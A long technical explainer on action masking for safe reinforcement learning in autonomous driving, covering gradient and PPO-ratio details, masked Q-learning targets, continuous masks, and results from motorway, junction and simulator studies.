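| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 38.5 | 17.4 |

On the three larger maps, most of the programs penalised for invalid orders learned to avoid them but scored almost nothing. The heaviest penalty did no better than the others on any map, probably because it discouraged the program from exploring.

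Naive masking achieved the best score on the smallest map, because the policy learned to cross the map for extra resources. But on the largest map, it took 49% of the training time to reach the target score, compared with 18% for the proper mask, and the policy changed much more from one update to the next.

The motorway example suggests why. Suppose "keep" and "right" both earn a return of 1, so there is no reason to prefer either. The updates from the proper gradient cancel out on average, but the average update from the naive gradient is −0.63 for "left", +0.39 for "keep" and +0.24 for "right". Training therefore keeps pushing "left" down although the car has learned nothing about it. If both returns were −1, the signs would flip and training would keep pushing "left" up.

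With their mask removed, the trained policies still scored 17.4 points on the largest map, but about 150 of their orders per game, out of a maximum of 200, went to squares with no unit on them.

### Does masking change the ratio in PPO?

The motorway system learns with proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which µRTS programs used too. PPO collects a batch of driving experience and uses it for several updates. The policy that collected the data soon differs from the one in training, so PPO tracks the difference with a ratio:

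r = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s).

A ratio above one means the action is more likely under the new policy than under the old one (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). PPO clips the ratio, for example to between 0.8 and 1.2, so that moving the policy further on a single batch doesn't improve the objective.

In the motorway paper, Krasowski and colleagues claim that masking leaves this ratio unchanged, and therefore PPO's objective and gradient too. They argue that masking does not modify the probabilities of safe actions, and that the chosen action is always safe. The chosen action is always safe, but masking does change the probabilities of safe actions. In the example, it raises the probability of "keep" from 0.23 to 0.62. The later survey by Krasowski and colleagues includes this change in its definition of the masked policy, which divides each safe action's probability by the total for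 all safe actions.

The claim could still hold if the division cancelled out of the ratio. Dividing by Z on both sides gives

masked ratio = unmasked ratio × Z_old / Z_new,

so the two ratios agree only if the total probability of the allowed actions stays the same. That is the case when the mask allows everything, but not in general.

Suppose an update raises the logit for "left" from 2.0 to 3.0 and leaves the other two unchanged. This can happen even though the mask blocks "left" here, because the network uses the same weights in every situation and changing left may have worked well in another one. The unmasked probability of "keep" falls from 0.231 to 0.111, a ratio of 0.48. The masked probability stays at 0.62, a ratio of 1. The masked ratio is correct because the update doesn't change how the car behaves in this situation.

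The wrong ratio distorts what the car learns. If keeping the lane turned out badly, the ratio of 0.48 is below the clipping limit of 0.8, so PPO clips the update as if the policy had already been corrected, and the decision has no effect. If keeping the lane turned out well, the decision counts at about half strength. With the masked ratio of 1, it counts fully in both cases.

*EF1-Constrained Nash Social Welfare with Identical Additive Valuations* (2026), a paper on dividing goods fairly, also concludes that its masked version of PPO must apply the same mask in the numerator and denominator of the ratio. In driving, it makes sense to store each mask with the decision it applied to, because recomputing it would mean repeating the whole safety check.

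Taken literally, the equations in the motorway paper describe naive masking, in which the car samples from the masked policy but training updates the unmasked one. The gradient would then be the wrong one of the two in the table above, even at the first update on a batch, when both ratios are still 1.

The agents may not have trained the way the equations describe. If the code applied the mask before calculating the probabilities, training was correct and only the explanation is wrong. If it used naive masking, the µRTS results suggest that learning would be slower and less steady, though the effect might be small with three actions instead of hundreds. Either way, the error doesn't affect safety, because the sampling step excludes blocked actions.

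### Why Q-learning needs the mask in three places

A deep Q-network gives each action a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward, instead of a probability. It therefore has nothing to renormalise, but the mask has to enter the algorithm at three points:

- When the car explores, it picks at random from the allowed actions only.
- When it uses what it has learned, it takes the allowed action with the highest value.
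- When it updates a value, it looks ahead only to actions that the next state allows.

Leaving the mask out of the first or second step would let the car carry out an unverified manoeuvre. The third step is easier to overlook because the car would remain safe without it. The network learns by moving Q(s, a) towards a target:

target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state and the maximum should run over the allowed actions a′ in that state.

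Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state where the values are 60 for "left", 40 for "keep" and 35 for "right", and the mask blocks "left". With γ = 0.99, the correct target is 1 + 0.99 × 40, or about 41. If the maximum includes "left", the target is about 60. The policy would then prefer this action to an alternative worth 50, even though the mask blocks the left change that the higher target assumes. It would repeat the mistake, because each update restores the inflated value. If the car has always trained with the mask, it has never tried "left" in that state, so no experience corrects the estimate of 60.

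Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Constrained Q-learning*, prove with a small counterexample that masking only the choice of action can lead to a worse policy than necessary. One branch of a decision tree returns 2, and the other leads to a fork where an unsafe path returns 3 and a safe path returns 1. An agent that masks only its choices learns that the fork is worth 3 and goes there, but the mask blocks the unsafe path, so it gets 1. An agent that also masks its updates learns that the fork is worth only 1, so it takes the branch that returns 2.

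A later test in the SUMO simulator compared agents that masked only their choices with agents that also masked their updates. The policy chose between keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, and earned more reward the closer it stayed to a desired speed. The mask blocked unsafe lane changes, enforced a keep-right rule and was meant to limit lane changes to two in 10 s. All agents learned from the same 500,000 recorded transitions, and each method had ten training runs. The agents that masked only their choices did not change lanes in any run. Those that also masked their updates drove faster and were the only ones to satisfy all the constraints at every step.

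This is strong evidence against leaving the mask out of the target, at least for a mask that blocks many actions. It is less conclusive for a pure collision mask, because the test combined the safety rule with two others. The safety rule was also weaker than set-based verification, since it assumed other vehicles would keep a constant speed.

Masked updates also need less data than updates with penalties. In larger versions of the tree, Kalweit and colleagues gave the competing program an infinitely large penalty for entering an unsafe state. The masked program still needed 25% fewer samples with one distracting branch, and up to 90% fewer with ten. The penalised program had to discover each unsafe path before ruling it out.

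Masking the target requires the next state's mask as well as the current one. Q-learning reuses old transitions many times, and the program by Kalweit and colleagues recomputes the allowed actions each time it draws a transition from memory. That is reasonable when the check is quick, but with the slow motorway verifier, storing the three digits of the next mask would take much less computation. If the next mask allows no actions, there is no maximum to take, and the target has to use the value of the fail-safe manoeuvre instead.

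### How unmasked training suppresses useful actions

The µRTS results show that penalties fail when most actions are invalid. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies one cause, using the example of a corridor that leads to a staircase. The action "descend" is useful only at the staircase, so training makes it less likely at every step along the corridor. Because the network uses the same weights for all positions, "descend" also becomes less likely at the staircase before the program has ever been there. When the program does reach the staircase, it hardly ever tries the action it needs.

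Their theorem puts a limit on the probability that remains. If a program has n actions, all equally likely at the start, then the probability of the suppressed action when it first becomes valid is at most

e^(−K) / n,

where K is the suppression built up over all previous updates. Each update adds more to K if the learning rate is high, if the program still tries the action often and it turns out badly, and if the new state looks similar to the old ones inside the network. For a policy with three actions and K = 5, the limit is 0.0067/3, or about 1 in 450, compared with 1 in 3 at the start.

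The theorem mainly requires that the invalid action be worse than the best valid one in every state visited so far, and that the network's internal description of the new state overlap with its descriptions of the old ones. The proof also assumes that these descriptions stay fixed during training, which is not true of deep networks. To keep the action's probability from falling to zero, a common remedy is an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of action varied. However, this also makes the program spend more time on invalid actions.

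Experiments with two adventure games fit the theory. In Craftax, which has 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase fell from 0.023 to below 0.0001 within 50 million frames of unmasked training, and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, the probability was between about 0.5 and 1. But the unmasked policies recovered in the end. With the largest of three network designs, the final score in Craftax was 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked policy scored slightly higher. Suppression therefore seems to slow training more than it lowers final performance, as long as the policy eventually reaches the states it needs.

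In heavy traffic, a lane change could be an action of this kind, since it is rarely safe but sometimes essential. An unmasked policy that has been penalised for hundreds of bad lane changes may not take the first good gap. But invalid actions may not always be worse in driving, because a conservative verifier also blocks manoeuvres that would have been safe and quick, and an unmasked policy could learn to choose those. None of the experiments involved driving, so the size of the effect in driving is unknown.

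### Whether the policy should see the mask

A mask prevents suppression, but it also removes the network's reason to learn which actions are valid. Zabounidis and colleagues compared the network's internal activity in states where an action was valid and states where it was invalid. After masked training, the two correlated at about 0.8 or more, so the network hardly distinguished between them. Without the mask, the score in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9, a much steeper drop than in µRTS, where the programs kept more than 40% of their score.

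The proposed remedy is to also train the network to predict the mask from its internal activity. Using these predictions in place of the real mask, the program scored 43.2. The predictions were 99% accurate, which is good enough for a game, but a car that checks its actions every 0.4 s would encounter wrong mask entries far too often, so it still needs the real verifier.

Predicting the mask might also help while the real mask is in use, because a network that has learned what closes the left lane could predict when it will open. The evidence is mixed. Adding mask prediction as a second task raised the Craftax score from 45.6 to 48.8 with the largest network, but the other two designs scored slightly lower with it.

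A simpler option is to give the network the mask as an input. The survey by Krasowski and colleagues allows for this by writing the policy as a function of both the state and the set of safe actions. The motorway agent does not receive the mask. Its 16 inputs cover the same nearby vehicles that the verifier checks, so in principle it could learn to compute most of the mask, though the calculation is fairly complicated.

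The case for giving the policy the mask as an input is stronger when the verifier uses information that the policy lacks, such as the exact road layout or a phantom vehicle behind a parked lorry. Two situations can then look identical to the policy although a lane change is possible in only one of them, and the network can only learn an average value for both. The mask adds three inputs, or 64 in the city system, which require little extra computation. They would not change which actions are allowed, so the safety guarantee would stay the same.

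### Penalties for running out of actions

Fail-safe manoeuvres are often abrupt. To discourage the policy from getting into situations that require them, a designer can subtract a penalty from the reward each time the mask allows no actions.

If only the fail-safe action is allowed, the masked softmax gives it a probability of 1 and its gradient is 1 − 1 = 0, so the policy learns nothing from the penalty about that decision. It can only learn about the earlier decisions that led the car there. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 10 points still counts as 9.5 five decisions earlier, when the car could perhaps have dropped back or stayed in its lane.

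Krasowski and colleagues found that masking studies either use the ordinary reward or add a term that reflects how much the mask has reduced the choice or how safe the situation is. The motorway system's penalty for driving too close is of the second type. Below the safe distance, the car loses

10 · (safe distance / actual distance − 1)

points. With a safe distance of 25 m, as in the motorway example, a gap of 20 m costs 2.5 points and a gap of 12.5 m costs 10. This gives the policy a gradual warning, whereas a penalty for an empty mask comes only when every regular option has gone.

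A penalty based on the number of blocked actions would teach the car to avoid the right-hand lane, because it can never change right from there. A penalty for an empty mask teaches the policy to avoid situations in which the verifier is strict, and these are not always the dangerous ones. If this penalty is too large, the car may stop attempting lane changes in dense traffic. The survey's experiments with penalties covered replacement and projection but not masking, so they do not show how large a penalty should be here, or whether one is needed. Even without a penalty, an unnecessary stop delays the car's progress towards its goal.

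### Masks for steering angles and accelerations

A list of ones and zeros doesn't work when the policy outputs a steering angle directly. In their survey, Krasowski and colleagues propose rescaling the policy's whole range to fit inside the safe range. If the policy can steer between −10° and 10°, but only angles between −4° and 4° are safe, the system multiplies each output by 0.4. Then 10° becomes 4°, 5° becomes 2°, and every output is safe. This also changes outputs that were already safe, so 3° becomes 1.2°, but the policy can learn to allow for this because the rule is consistent.

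This version requires both ranges to have the same centre. If the safe angles ran from −10° to 2°, the system could use only those between −2° and 2°. With two quantities, such as steering and braking, the safe set must also be a rectangle. Real limits are rarely rectangular, because a tyre that is braking hard has less grip for steering.

Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, extend the idea to other convex shapes, meaning shapes without dents or holes. They propose three methods:

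- The ray mask draws a line from the centre of the safe set through the policy's action and shortens the distance in proportion. If the full range ends 10 units from the centre in that direction and the safe set ends at 4, an action 5 units out moves to 2.
- The generator mask describes the safe set as a centre plus a fixed number of arrows, each of which can be scaled by a factor between −1 and 1. The policy chooses the factors, and any choice gives a safe action.
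- The distributional mask sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero and renormalises the rest, so it is the direct counterpart of the masked softmax.

The motorway paper's claim is correct for the ray mask. Each original action corresponds to exactly one safe action, and the conversion does not depend on the network's weights, so it cancels out of the PPO ratio and the gradient is the same as without the mask. For the distributional mask, the correct gradient includes a term for the total probability of the safe set, the continuous version of Z. Stolz and colleagues found this term too hard to compute and treated it as constant, which amounts to naive masking. They suggest that the resulting bias may explain why this method learned somewhat less well.

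The masks were tested on four simulated control tasks, none of which involved driving. In the simplest, a point had to reach a goal on the far side of an obstacle. Ordinary PPO finished with an average return of −71, compared with −20 for the ray mask, −14 for the distributional mask and +19 for the generator mask. On two tasks with simulated quadrotors, the three masks performed about equally well and all did better than ordinary PPO.

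In the fourth task, a walking robot had to stay within a power limit that ruled out more than 92% of its possible actions. The average return was 1,942 with the ray mask and 1,444 with the generator mask. With ordinary PPO it was about 1, because each attempt ended as soon as the robot exceeded the limit. The distributional mask took about 170 times as long to compute as ordinary PPO and was too slow to test. The ray mask took 2.7 times as long and the generator mask 1.6 times, both excluding the time needed to find a state-dependent safe set.

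All three methods need a single convex safe set, which is a serious limitation for driving. If an obstacle blocks the middle of the road, the car may be able to pass on the left or on the right. Any convex set that contains both options also contains the path straight into the obstacle, so the verifier has to discard one side. Stolz and colleagues suggest combining discrete and continuous choices for such cases. A policy could then choose the side from a short list with an ordinary action mask, and a continuous mask could limit the steering angle on that side.

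## What driving experiments measured

The most detailed measurements of masking in driving come from the 2020 motorway study and the 2022 city study. Both used recorded German traffic, and in both the fully masked car never caused a collision in the tests. But it reached its destination less often than an unmasked car, and in the city it usually failed to get there. Newer studies place filtered policies among simulated drivers who react to the car, and some of those policies crash.

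### Motorway driving with and without a mask

Krasowski and colleagues took their motorway traffic from highD, a dataset with 5.1 hours of traffic recorded by drone at six places in Germany with two or three lanes. To turn a recording into a task, they replaced one vehicle with the ego vehicle. The goal was the spot where the replaced vehicle had ended up, usually about 12.5 s later, and the ego vehicle had to touch it before the recording ended. They trained on 80% of the scenarios and tested on the rest.

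The experiment used four agents. Two had a plain network (MLP) that receives only the current state, and two had a network with a memory of earlier states (LSTM). One agent of each type trained with the mask and the other without it. All four learned with PPO, which reached the goal in 93.5% of test scenarios in a preliminary comparison, against 91.8% and 89.7% for two other algorithms. That comparison left out the mask, so it does not show which algorithm learns best with one.

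The unmasked agents caused collisions during training, and the masked agents caused none. At first, the unmasked agents changed lanes about five times per scenario and the masked agents about once. Both settled at roughly 0.2 lane changes per scenario, twice the rate of the recorded drivers, though the masked agents settled sooner.

Krasowski and colleagues then tested every agent both with and without the mask:

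| Mask in training | Mask in the test | Goal reached, LSTM | Collisions, LSTM | Goal reached, MLP | Collisions, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 95.0% | 1.3% | 97.1% | 0.8% |
| Yes | Yes | 87.5% | 0% | 75.4% | 0% |
| Yes | No | About 70% | 23% | About 36% | 27% |
| No | Yes | About 87% | 0% | About 87% | 0% |

For agents whose mask was removed for the test, the paper reports only that the goal-reaching rate was 25% and 62% lower than that of the unmasked agents. The rates of 70% and 36% are calculated from those reductions.

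The unmasked agents collided in about 1% of scenarios, each lasting only 12.5 s. At that rate, they would crash once every 16 to 26 minutes. The mask prevented all of these crashes, but it reduced goal-reaching by 7.5 percentage points for the LSTM agent and almost 22 points for the MLP agent. Krasowski and colleagues call the masked agent's goal-reaching "comparable" to that of the unmasked agents, which is reasonable for the LSTM agent but not for the MLP agent.

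The tasks were also fairly easy. The recorded drivers changed lanes about once in ten scenarios, so staying in lane was probably enough in the other nine. The masked MLP agent missed the goal in almost a quarter of scenarios, so it must have failed in many where it only had to stay in its lane. Slow driving is an unlikely cause, because all the agents drove at almost the same average speed as the human drivers. The mask may have blocked the agent from returning after it left its lane, but the paper does not break down the failures.

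The masked agents also never violated the safe distance to the vehicle ahead. The recorded drivers whom the agents replaced sometimes did, and the unmasked agents did so more often.

### When to apply the mask

When the mask was removed, the agents that had trained with it crashed in about a quarter of scenarios, or roughly once every 50 seconds of driving. They were about 18 to 34 times as likely to crash as the agents that had never used a mask. Krasowski and colleagues explain that the masked agents had not experienced dangerous situations in training, so they never learned to avoid them. The µRTS programs also got worse without their masks, but an invalid order there only wasted a turn.

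If the verifier fails on the road, letting such a policy drive unmasked is therefore one of the worst responses. The car should carry out its stored fail-safe manoeuvre instead.

In the reverse experiment, agents trained without the mask and given it only for the test caused no collisions and reached the goal in about 87% of scenarios. Adding the mask after training lowered the goal-reaching rate by 8 to 10 percentage points, because the mask blocked some manoeuvres the policy would have used. Training with the mask lowered the rate by another 12 points for the MLP agent but did not lower it further for the LSTM agent.

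These results suggest that a policy trained entirely in simulation doesn't need the mask until deployment. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and training without the verifier takes far less computing time, even though it needs more steps. A policy that learns in a real car needs the mask from the start.

This conclusion is less certain than it looks in the table. Each combination of network and training method had only one agent, so the 12-point gap could be partly chance. The motorway tasks also rarely required a lane change, so the mask seldom blocked actions chosen by a policy trained without it. In the lane-change experiment by Kalweit and colleagues, agents that applied the mask when choosing actions but not in their updates stopped changing lanes altogether. Training without a mask might therefore work less well in tasks where blocked actions matter more. The city study did not repeat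 the crossed test.

### City driving and its two safety tests

For the city study, Krasowski and colleagues used inD, a set of recordings from junctions in Aachen. They chose two four-way junctions, Bendplatz and Frankenburg, and a T-junction at Heckstraße. As in the motorway study, the ego vehicle replaced one recorded vehicle in each scenario. This gave 4,829 scenarios, split 70% for training and 30% for testing. The three test sets contained about 590, 570 and 290 scenarios.

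At each junction, they trained four agents for 500,000 steps each. One used the full mask, which combines the lane test and the junction test. Two others used only one of these tests. The baseline agent had no safety check, but its mask still removed meaningless actions. Each cell gives the goal-reaching rate in the test, followed by the collision rate:

| Safety check | Bendplatz | Frankenburg | Heckstraße |
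|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 65.9% / 4.1% | 44.4% / 7.2% | 75.0% / 1.4% |
| Lane test only | 75.8% / 1.9% | 54.6% / 4.6% | 71.2% / 2.4% |
| Junction test only | 43.3% / 4.5% | 30.4% / 4.9% | 51.7% / 2.4% |
| Both tests | 29.9% / 0% | 25.3% / 0% | 28.8% / 0% |

With both tests, the car caused no collisions in about 1,450 test scenarios, but at every junction it failed to reach the goal in at least 70% of them. A parked car would also cause no collisions, so the collision rate means little without the goal-reaching rate. A human driver had completed each of these journeys in the original recording. The baseline also did poorly by comparison, missing many goals and still crashing.

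Neither test was enough on its own. The lane test ignores crossing traffic, so some collisions were to be expected. With only the junction test, the collision rate was lower than the baseline's at Frankenburg but slightly higher at the other two sites. The higher rates may be because the junction test accepts hard acceleration as a way out of the junction without checking for a vehicle further along the lane.

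The junction test also accounts for most of the lost progress. Used alone, it lowered the goal-reaching rate to 14 to 23 points below the baseline. Adding the lane test lowered the rate by another 5 to 23 points, although the lane test by itself raised it at two sites. The further drop may occur because the full mask also blocks actions that can pass each test, but not both with the same fail-safe manoeuvre.

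The reward may also have made the fully masked agent hesitant. The agent gained 50 points for reaching the goal, lost 10 for running out of time, and lost 10 each time an empty mask triggered the fail-safe manoeuvre. Entering a busy junction and getting stuck could therefore lose it more points than waiting outside until time ran out. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the low rate mainly to cautious parameter settings, but their experiment does not separate these causes.

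The most surprising result came from the lane test, which raised the goal-reaching rate by about ten percentage points and reduced collisions at Bendplatz and Frankenburg. Krasowski and colleagues conclude that an agent learns better when it chooses among fewer, safer actions. At Heckstraße, the lane-only agent did worse than the baseline on both measures in the test scenarios, although it had done slightly better in the training scenarios. The higher collision rate there amounts to about seven crashes instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

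Short training could also have favoured the lane test. The unmasked motorway agents needed three million steps, six times as many as the city agents received, for what was probably an easier task. The city baseline might have caught up with more training. In that case, the lane test would have made learning faster without improving the final policy.

### What recorded traffic leaves out

Recorded vehicles do not react to the ego vehicle. If the ego vehicle stops where the original driver kept going, the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and hits it. The motorway study leaves scenarios with such crashes out of the evaluation, and the city study leaves the crashes out of the collision rate, so a rate of 0% does not mean that nothing hit the ego vehicle.

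The published results do not include the number of collisions this rule removed. The number matters most for the fully masked city agent, because its fail-safe manoeuvre can involve braking at 8 m/s² in the middle of the road. Many real drivers would stop in time behind it, but some would not. These collisions can also lower the measured goal-reaching rate, if another vehicle ends a journey that the ego vehicle would have completed.

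It is hard to say whether real traffic would be easier or harder. Recorded drivers never slow down to let the ego vehicle in, which makes the task harder than it would be among considerate drivers. But every recording also has a gap where the removed vehicle was, moving at exactly the right speed to reach the goal, and real traffic may not have one.

The city study leaves out pedestrians, cyclists, the T-junction where the masked car mostly stopped, and the scenarios with unsafe starts. The software received the exact position and speed of every vehicle, and nothing blocked its view.

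Neither study tested what happens when sensors fail. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* describes a related experiment by Tsampazis and colleagues with a simulated wheeled robot whose mask relied on cheap distance and touch sensors. The paper reports that the robot succeeded in more than 98% of runs and still coped with half of its distance sensors switched off. The robot's task of avoiding obstacles is much simpler than driving in traffic, where an undetected vehicle may be approaching at 40 m/s.

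Even for scenarios like those in the city study, 1,450 tests without a collision show only that the collision rate is probably below 0.2%. If each scenario lasted half a minute, a rate of 0.2% would mean about one crash every four hours. The case for the mask's safety therefore depends mainly on the proof behind it. The experiments show that the software worked as intended and that the recorded drivers did nothing that led the masked car to cause a crash.

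### Simulated drivers who react

In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani (2026) trained a policy for a 44-tonne truck on a three-lane motorway. They used the traffic simulator SUMO, in which other vehicles follow a driver model and respond to the truck. The policy can change the truck's target speed, its time gap to the vehicle ahead or its lane. A lane change takes 4 s, and the mask allows it only if the gaps to the relevant vehicles are large enough. This check assumes constant speeds, so it gives no hard guarantee of safety. The mask does not restrict changes to the target speed or time gap, and a conventional controller keeps the distance to the vehicle ahead.

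A user can choose how much weight the policy gives to safety, travel time and energy. The reward subtracts 1,000 euros for a collision and adds 4.41 euros for a completed trip. If the user gives safety a very low weight, the collision penalty almost disappears, but the mask still blocks the same lane changes. This is an advantage of keeping the safety check outside the reward.

When Pathare and colleagues removed the mask in medium traffic, they found fewer collision-free policies among the best trade-offs between cost and time. The size of the effect is hard to judge, because they show only policies without collisions and tested each one in five episodes. A policy that crashes in 45% of episodes would have a 5% chance of completing five without a crash.

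In a second 2026 study, *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues tested much less cooperative drivers. They combined safe-distance rules with up to 11 deep Q-networks. The rules check the gaps ahead and behind in both the ego vehicle's lane and the neighbouring lane. For each combination of results, a table lists which actions are safe among speeding up, holding speed, slowing down and changing lanes. If only the gap to the vehicle ahead is too short, for example, the car may slow down or change lanes.

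One network chooses among all four actions. If the table forbids its choice, a network trained without that action chooses among the other three. If the table forbids that choice too, another network chooses between the remaining two. The car takes the last action if the table forbids the other three. Each network chooses before its choice is checked against the table, but the car can only carry out an action that the table allows, so the result is much like that of a mask.

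The table always allows at least one action, but that action is not always safe. If the vehicles ahead and behind are both too close and the neighbouring lane is not free, the table makes the car hold its speed. Holding speed may be the least bad option, but it is not a verified fail-safe manoeuvre.

Yan and colleagues tested the system in CARLA with aggressive, normal and cautious drivers. In a harder version, a car in the next lane could force its way across when the ego vehicle came close. The chance was one in nine for an aggressive driver and one in 27 for a cautious one. The next table shows the share of test episodes without a collision. "Rule check" means the car takes the highest-valued action that passes the rules, as a masked deep Q-network would. "Better lane tracking" adds several changes to how the system assigns vehicles to lanes and picks a target lane.

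| Scenario | No check | Rule check | Rule check with better lane tracking | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Joining the highway | 97.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Leaving the highway | 62.1% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 100% |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 5.0% | 38.0% | 87.5% | 92.9% |
| Joining, forced lane changes | 62.0% | 89.7% | 88.5% | 95.4% |
| Leaving, forced lane changes | 27.5% | 66.6% | 85.8% | 92.7% |

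In normal traffic, the rule check alone prevented almost every collision. With the same check, the car crashed in 62% of episodes on the two-lane road with forced lane changes. Even a perfect result in ordinary traffic is therefore weak evidence of safety when others drive recklessly. These figures include every collision, including those caused by the other driver, so they are not comparable with the 0% in the studies by Krasowski and colleagues.

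Most of the safety improvement on the two-lane road came from better lane tracking in the check, rather than from changes to how the car chose among the actions that passed. With better tracking, a car partly across the lane line counts as being in both lanes, so the check can respond while that car is still cutting in. The extra networks seem to matter less. The system with all its networks but without its special reward for lane keeping and lane changing avoided collisions in 87.1% of episodes, about the same as the rule check with better lane tracking.

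The full system helped more clearly with completing a manoeuvre. In normal traffic, it left the highway at the right exit in 80.2% of episodes, compared with 42.3% for the rule check alone and 50.2% with better lane tracking.

On a road with more than two lanes, the full system had no collisions in normal traffic but crashed in 13.4% of episodes with forced lane changes. Yan and colleagues conclude that their method remains collision-free in training and deployment, but in deployment this was true only in normal traffic. In all of these tests, the ego vehicle could drive no faster than 10 m/s (36 km/h) and received exact positions from the simulator. At motorway speeds, it would have much less time to respond to a car cutting in.

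Policies that rely on soft constraints also commit violations when other vehicles react to them. *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) tested five such algorithms, each with and without an added prediction of future violations. It used 1,000 scenarios from each of two large driving datasets, with other vehicles responding to the ego vehicle. Colliding or leaving the road added 2 penalty points. Every version averaged between 1.15 and 5.17 points per scenario, while the expert driver scored 0.16 on one dataset and 0.07 on the other. None of the policies used a mask, and the penalty does not separate collisions from leaving the road, so the study shows only that soft constraints left many violations.

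A shield can also check a whole sequence of actions, which suits manoeuvres that take several steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) does this with learned safety estimates. In LogiCity, a city simulator less realistic than CARLA, the method led to considerably fewer violations than a shield that checked single actions, and the agent still solved its tasks optimally. Like other learned checks, the method gives no hard guarantee. The paper leaves tests in CARLA for future work.

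### Tests in real cars

No learned driving policy with an action mask is known to have been tested in a real car. Even tests in realistic simulators are recent. *Towards Responsible AI*, a 2025 thesis, claims the first use of shielding for collision avoidance in a realistic driving simulator. Its shields, tested in CARLA, account for delayed observations, which any real car would have.

The BMW tests near Munich and in the car park covered the prediction of other road users and the fail-safe stop, but a learned policy did not choose the manoeuvres in either test. Yan and colleagues plan to add perception and trajectory planning before they move towards real-world experiments. Krasowski and colleagues would first have to extend the city system to include pedestrians, cyclists and all urban traffic rules.

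## Masking compared with correcting the action afterwards

A filter can also let the policy choose freely and correct the choice if it is unsafe. With the same verifier, correcting by replacement or projection keeps the car as safe as masking does. The methods differ in what the car does when its policy prefers an unsafe action, and in what the policy learns as a result.

### Where the blocked probability goes

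In the motorway example, the policy would change left with a probability of 63%, keep its lane with 23% and change right with 14%. The left change fails the check, so each method has to reassign that 63% to other actions.

| Method | Keep the lane | Change right | Fail-safe manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 62% | 38% | 0% |
| Replacement with a random safe action | 55% | 45% | 0% |
| Replacement with the fail-safe manoeuvre | 23% | 14% | 63% |
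| Projection, if "keep" counts as nearest to "left" | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Masking preserves the policy's preference for "keep" over "right". Random replacement splits the blocked 63% equally between the two, which weakens this preference and makes the car explore more. Fail-safe replacement would make the car abandon normal driving in almost two thirds of cases, even though two regular manoeuvres are safe.

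Projection needs a measure of distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues point out that a list of discrete actions may have no suitable one. "Keep" is plausibly closer to "left" than "right" is, but it is much harder to say whether braking in the current lane or a gentle lane change is closer to an accelerating lane change.

With continuous actions, distance is easy to define, but projection concentrates the policy's actions at the edge of the safe set. Suppose a policy picks any acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s² with equal probability, and everything up to 1 m/s² is safe. Projection changes every choice above the limit to 1 m/s², so the car accelerates at the limit 37.5% of the time. In experiments, Krasowski and colleagues found that an action at the limit often left few safe actions for the next step. Small rounding errors could also leave the projection without a solution.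 The researchers suggest moving the action some way inside the safe set instead of to its edge.

If a trained policy always takes its highest-valued safe action, it matters less whether unsafe actions are removed before or after it chooses. *Enforcing state-dependent action bounds on reinforcement learning policies* describes these as two ways to prune the same list of actions.

### Which action to record

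Suppose the policy chooses "left", the filter makes the car keep its lane, and the car earns a reward of 1. The learning algorithm needs a record of the action and its reward, but the chosen action and the executed one are now different. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options:

- Record "left" with the reward the car earned.
- Record "left" and subtract a penalty because the filter intervened.
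- Record "keep" with the reward the car earned.
- Record both "left" with the penalty and "keep" without it.

Recording "left" may look like a mistake, but it is consistent if the filter counts as part of the environment. The policy then learns what happens when it asks for a left change in this situation. With random replacement, the expected reward for any unsafe action is

Σ π_r(ã | s) · r(s, ã),

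where the sum runs over the safe actions ã and π_r is the probability that the filter picks each one. If "keep" earns 1 and "right" earns 0, asking for "left" earns 0.5 on average, so the policy learns to ask for "keep". If the filter always substitutes "keep", both requests earn the same, and the policy has no reason to stop asking for "left". A penalty gives it one.

Recording "keep" correctly describes what the car did, but the policy did not choose that action. This is a problem for on-policy algorithms such as PPO, which assume that the current policy produced their data. With random replacement, the car keeps its lane 55% of the time, while the policy's own probability for "keep" is 23%. Off-policy algorithms such as Q-learning can also learn from actions that the policy did not choose.

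With discrete masking, the car executes the action the policy chose, so training can record that action without ambiguity. The chosen and executed actions differ only when the mask allows no actions and a fallback outside the policy's list takes over. A continuous mask that rescales the policy's output changes almost every action, so training has to record the original output consistently.

### A benchmark without traffic

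Krasowski and colleagues compared all three methods on two simulated control tasks. In one, the policy balances a pendulum upright. In the other, it holds a quadrotor that can move only in a vertical plane at a fixed point despite random disturbances. They used five algorithm variants and trained each configuration ten times. DQN and one version of PPO chose from discrete actions, while another version of PPO and two off-policy algorithms, TD3 and SAC, used continuous ones. All three methods used the same set of safe states.

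None of the three methods violated the safety limits. On the quadrotor, the unfiltered versions of the three continuous algorithms still had violation rates of about 95% after training.

The table gives average quadrotor scores after training for four of the variants, where scores closer to zero are better. For replacement and projection, the chosen action was recorded during training without a penalty.

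| Algorithm | Random replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, discrete | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| PPO, discrete | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| PPO, continuous | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| TD3, continuous | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |

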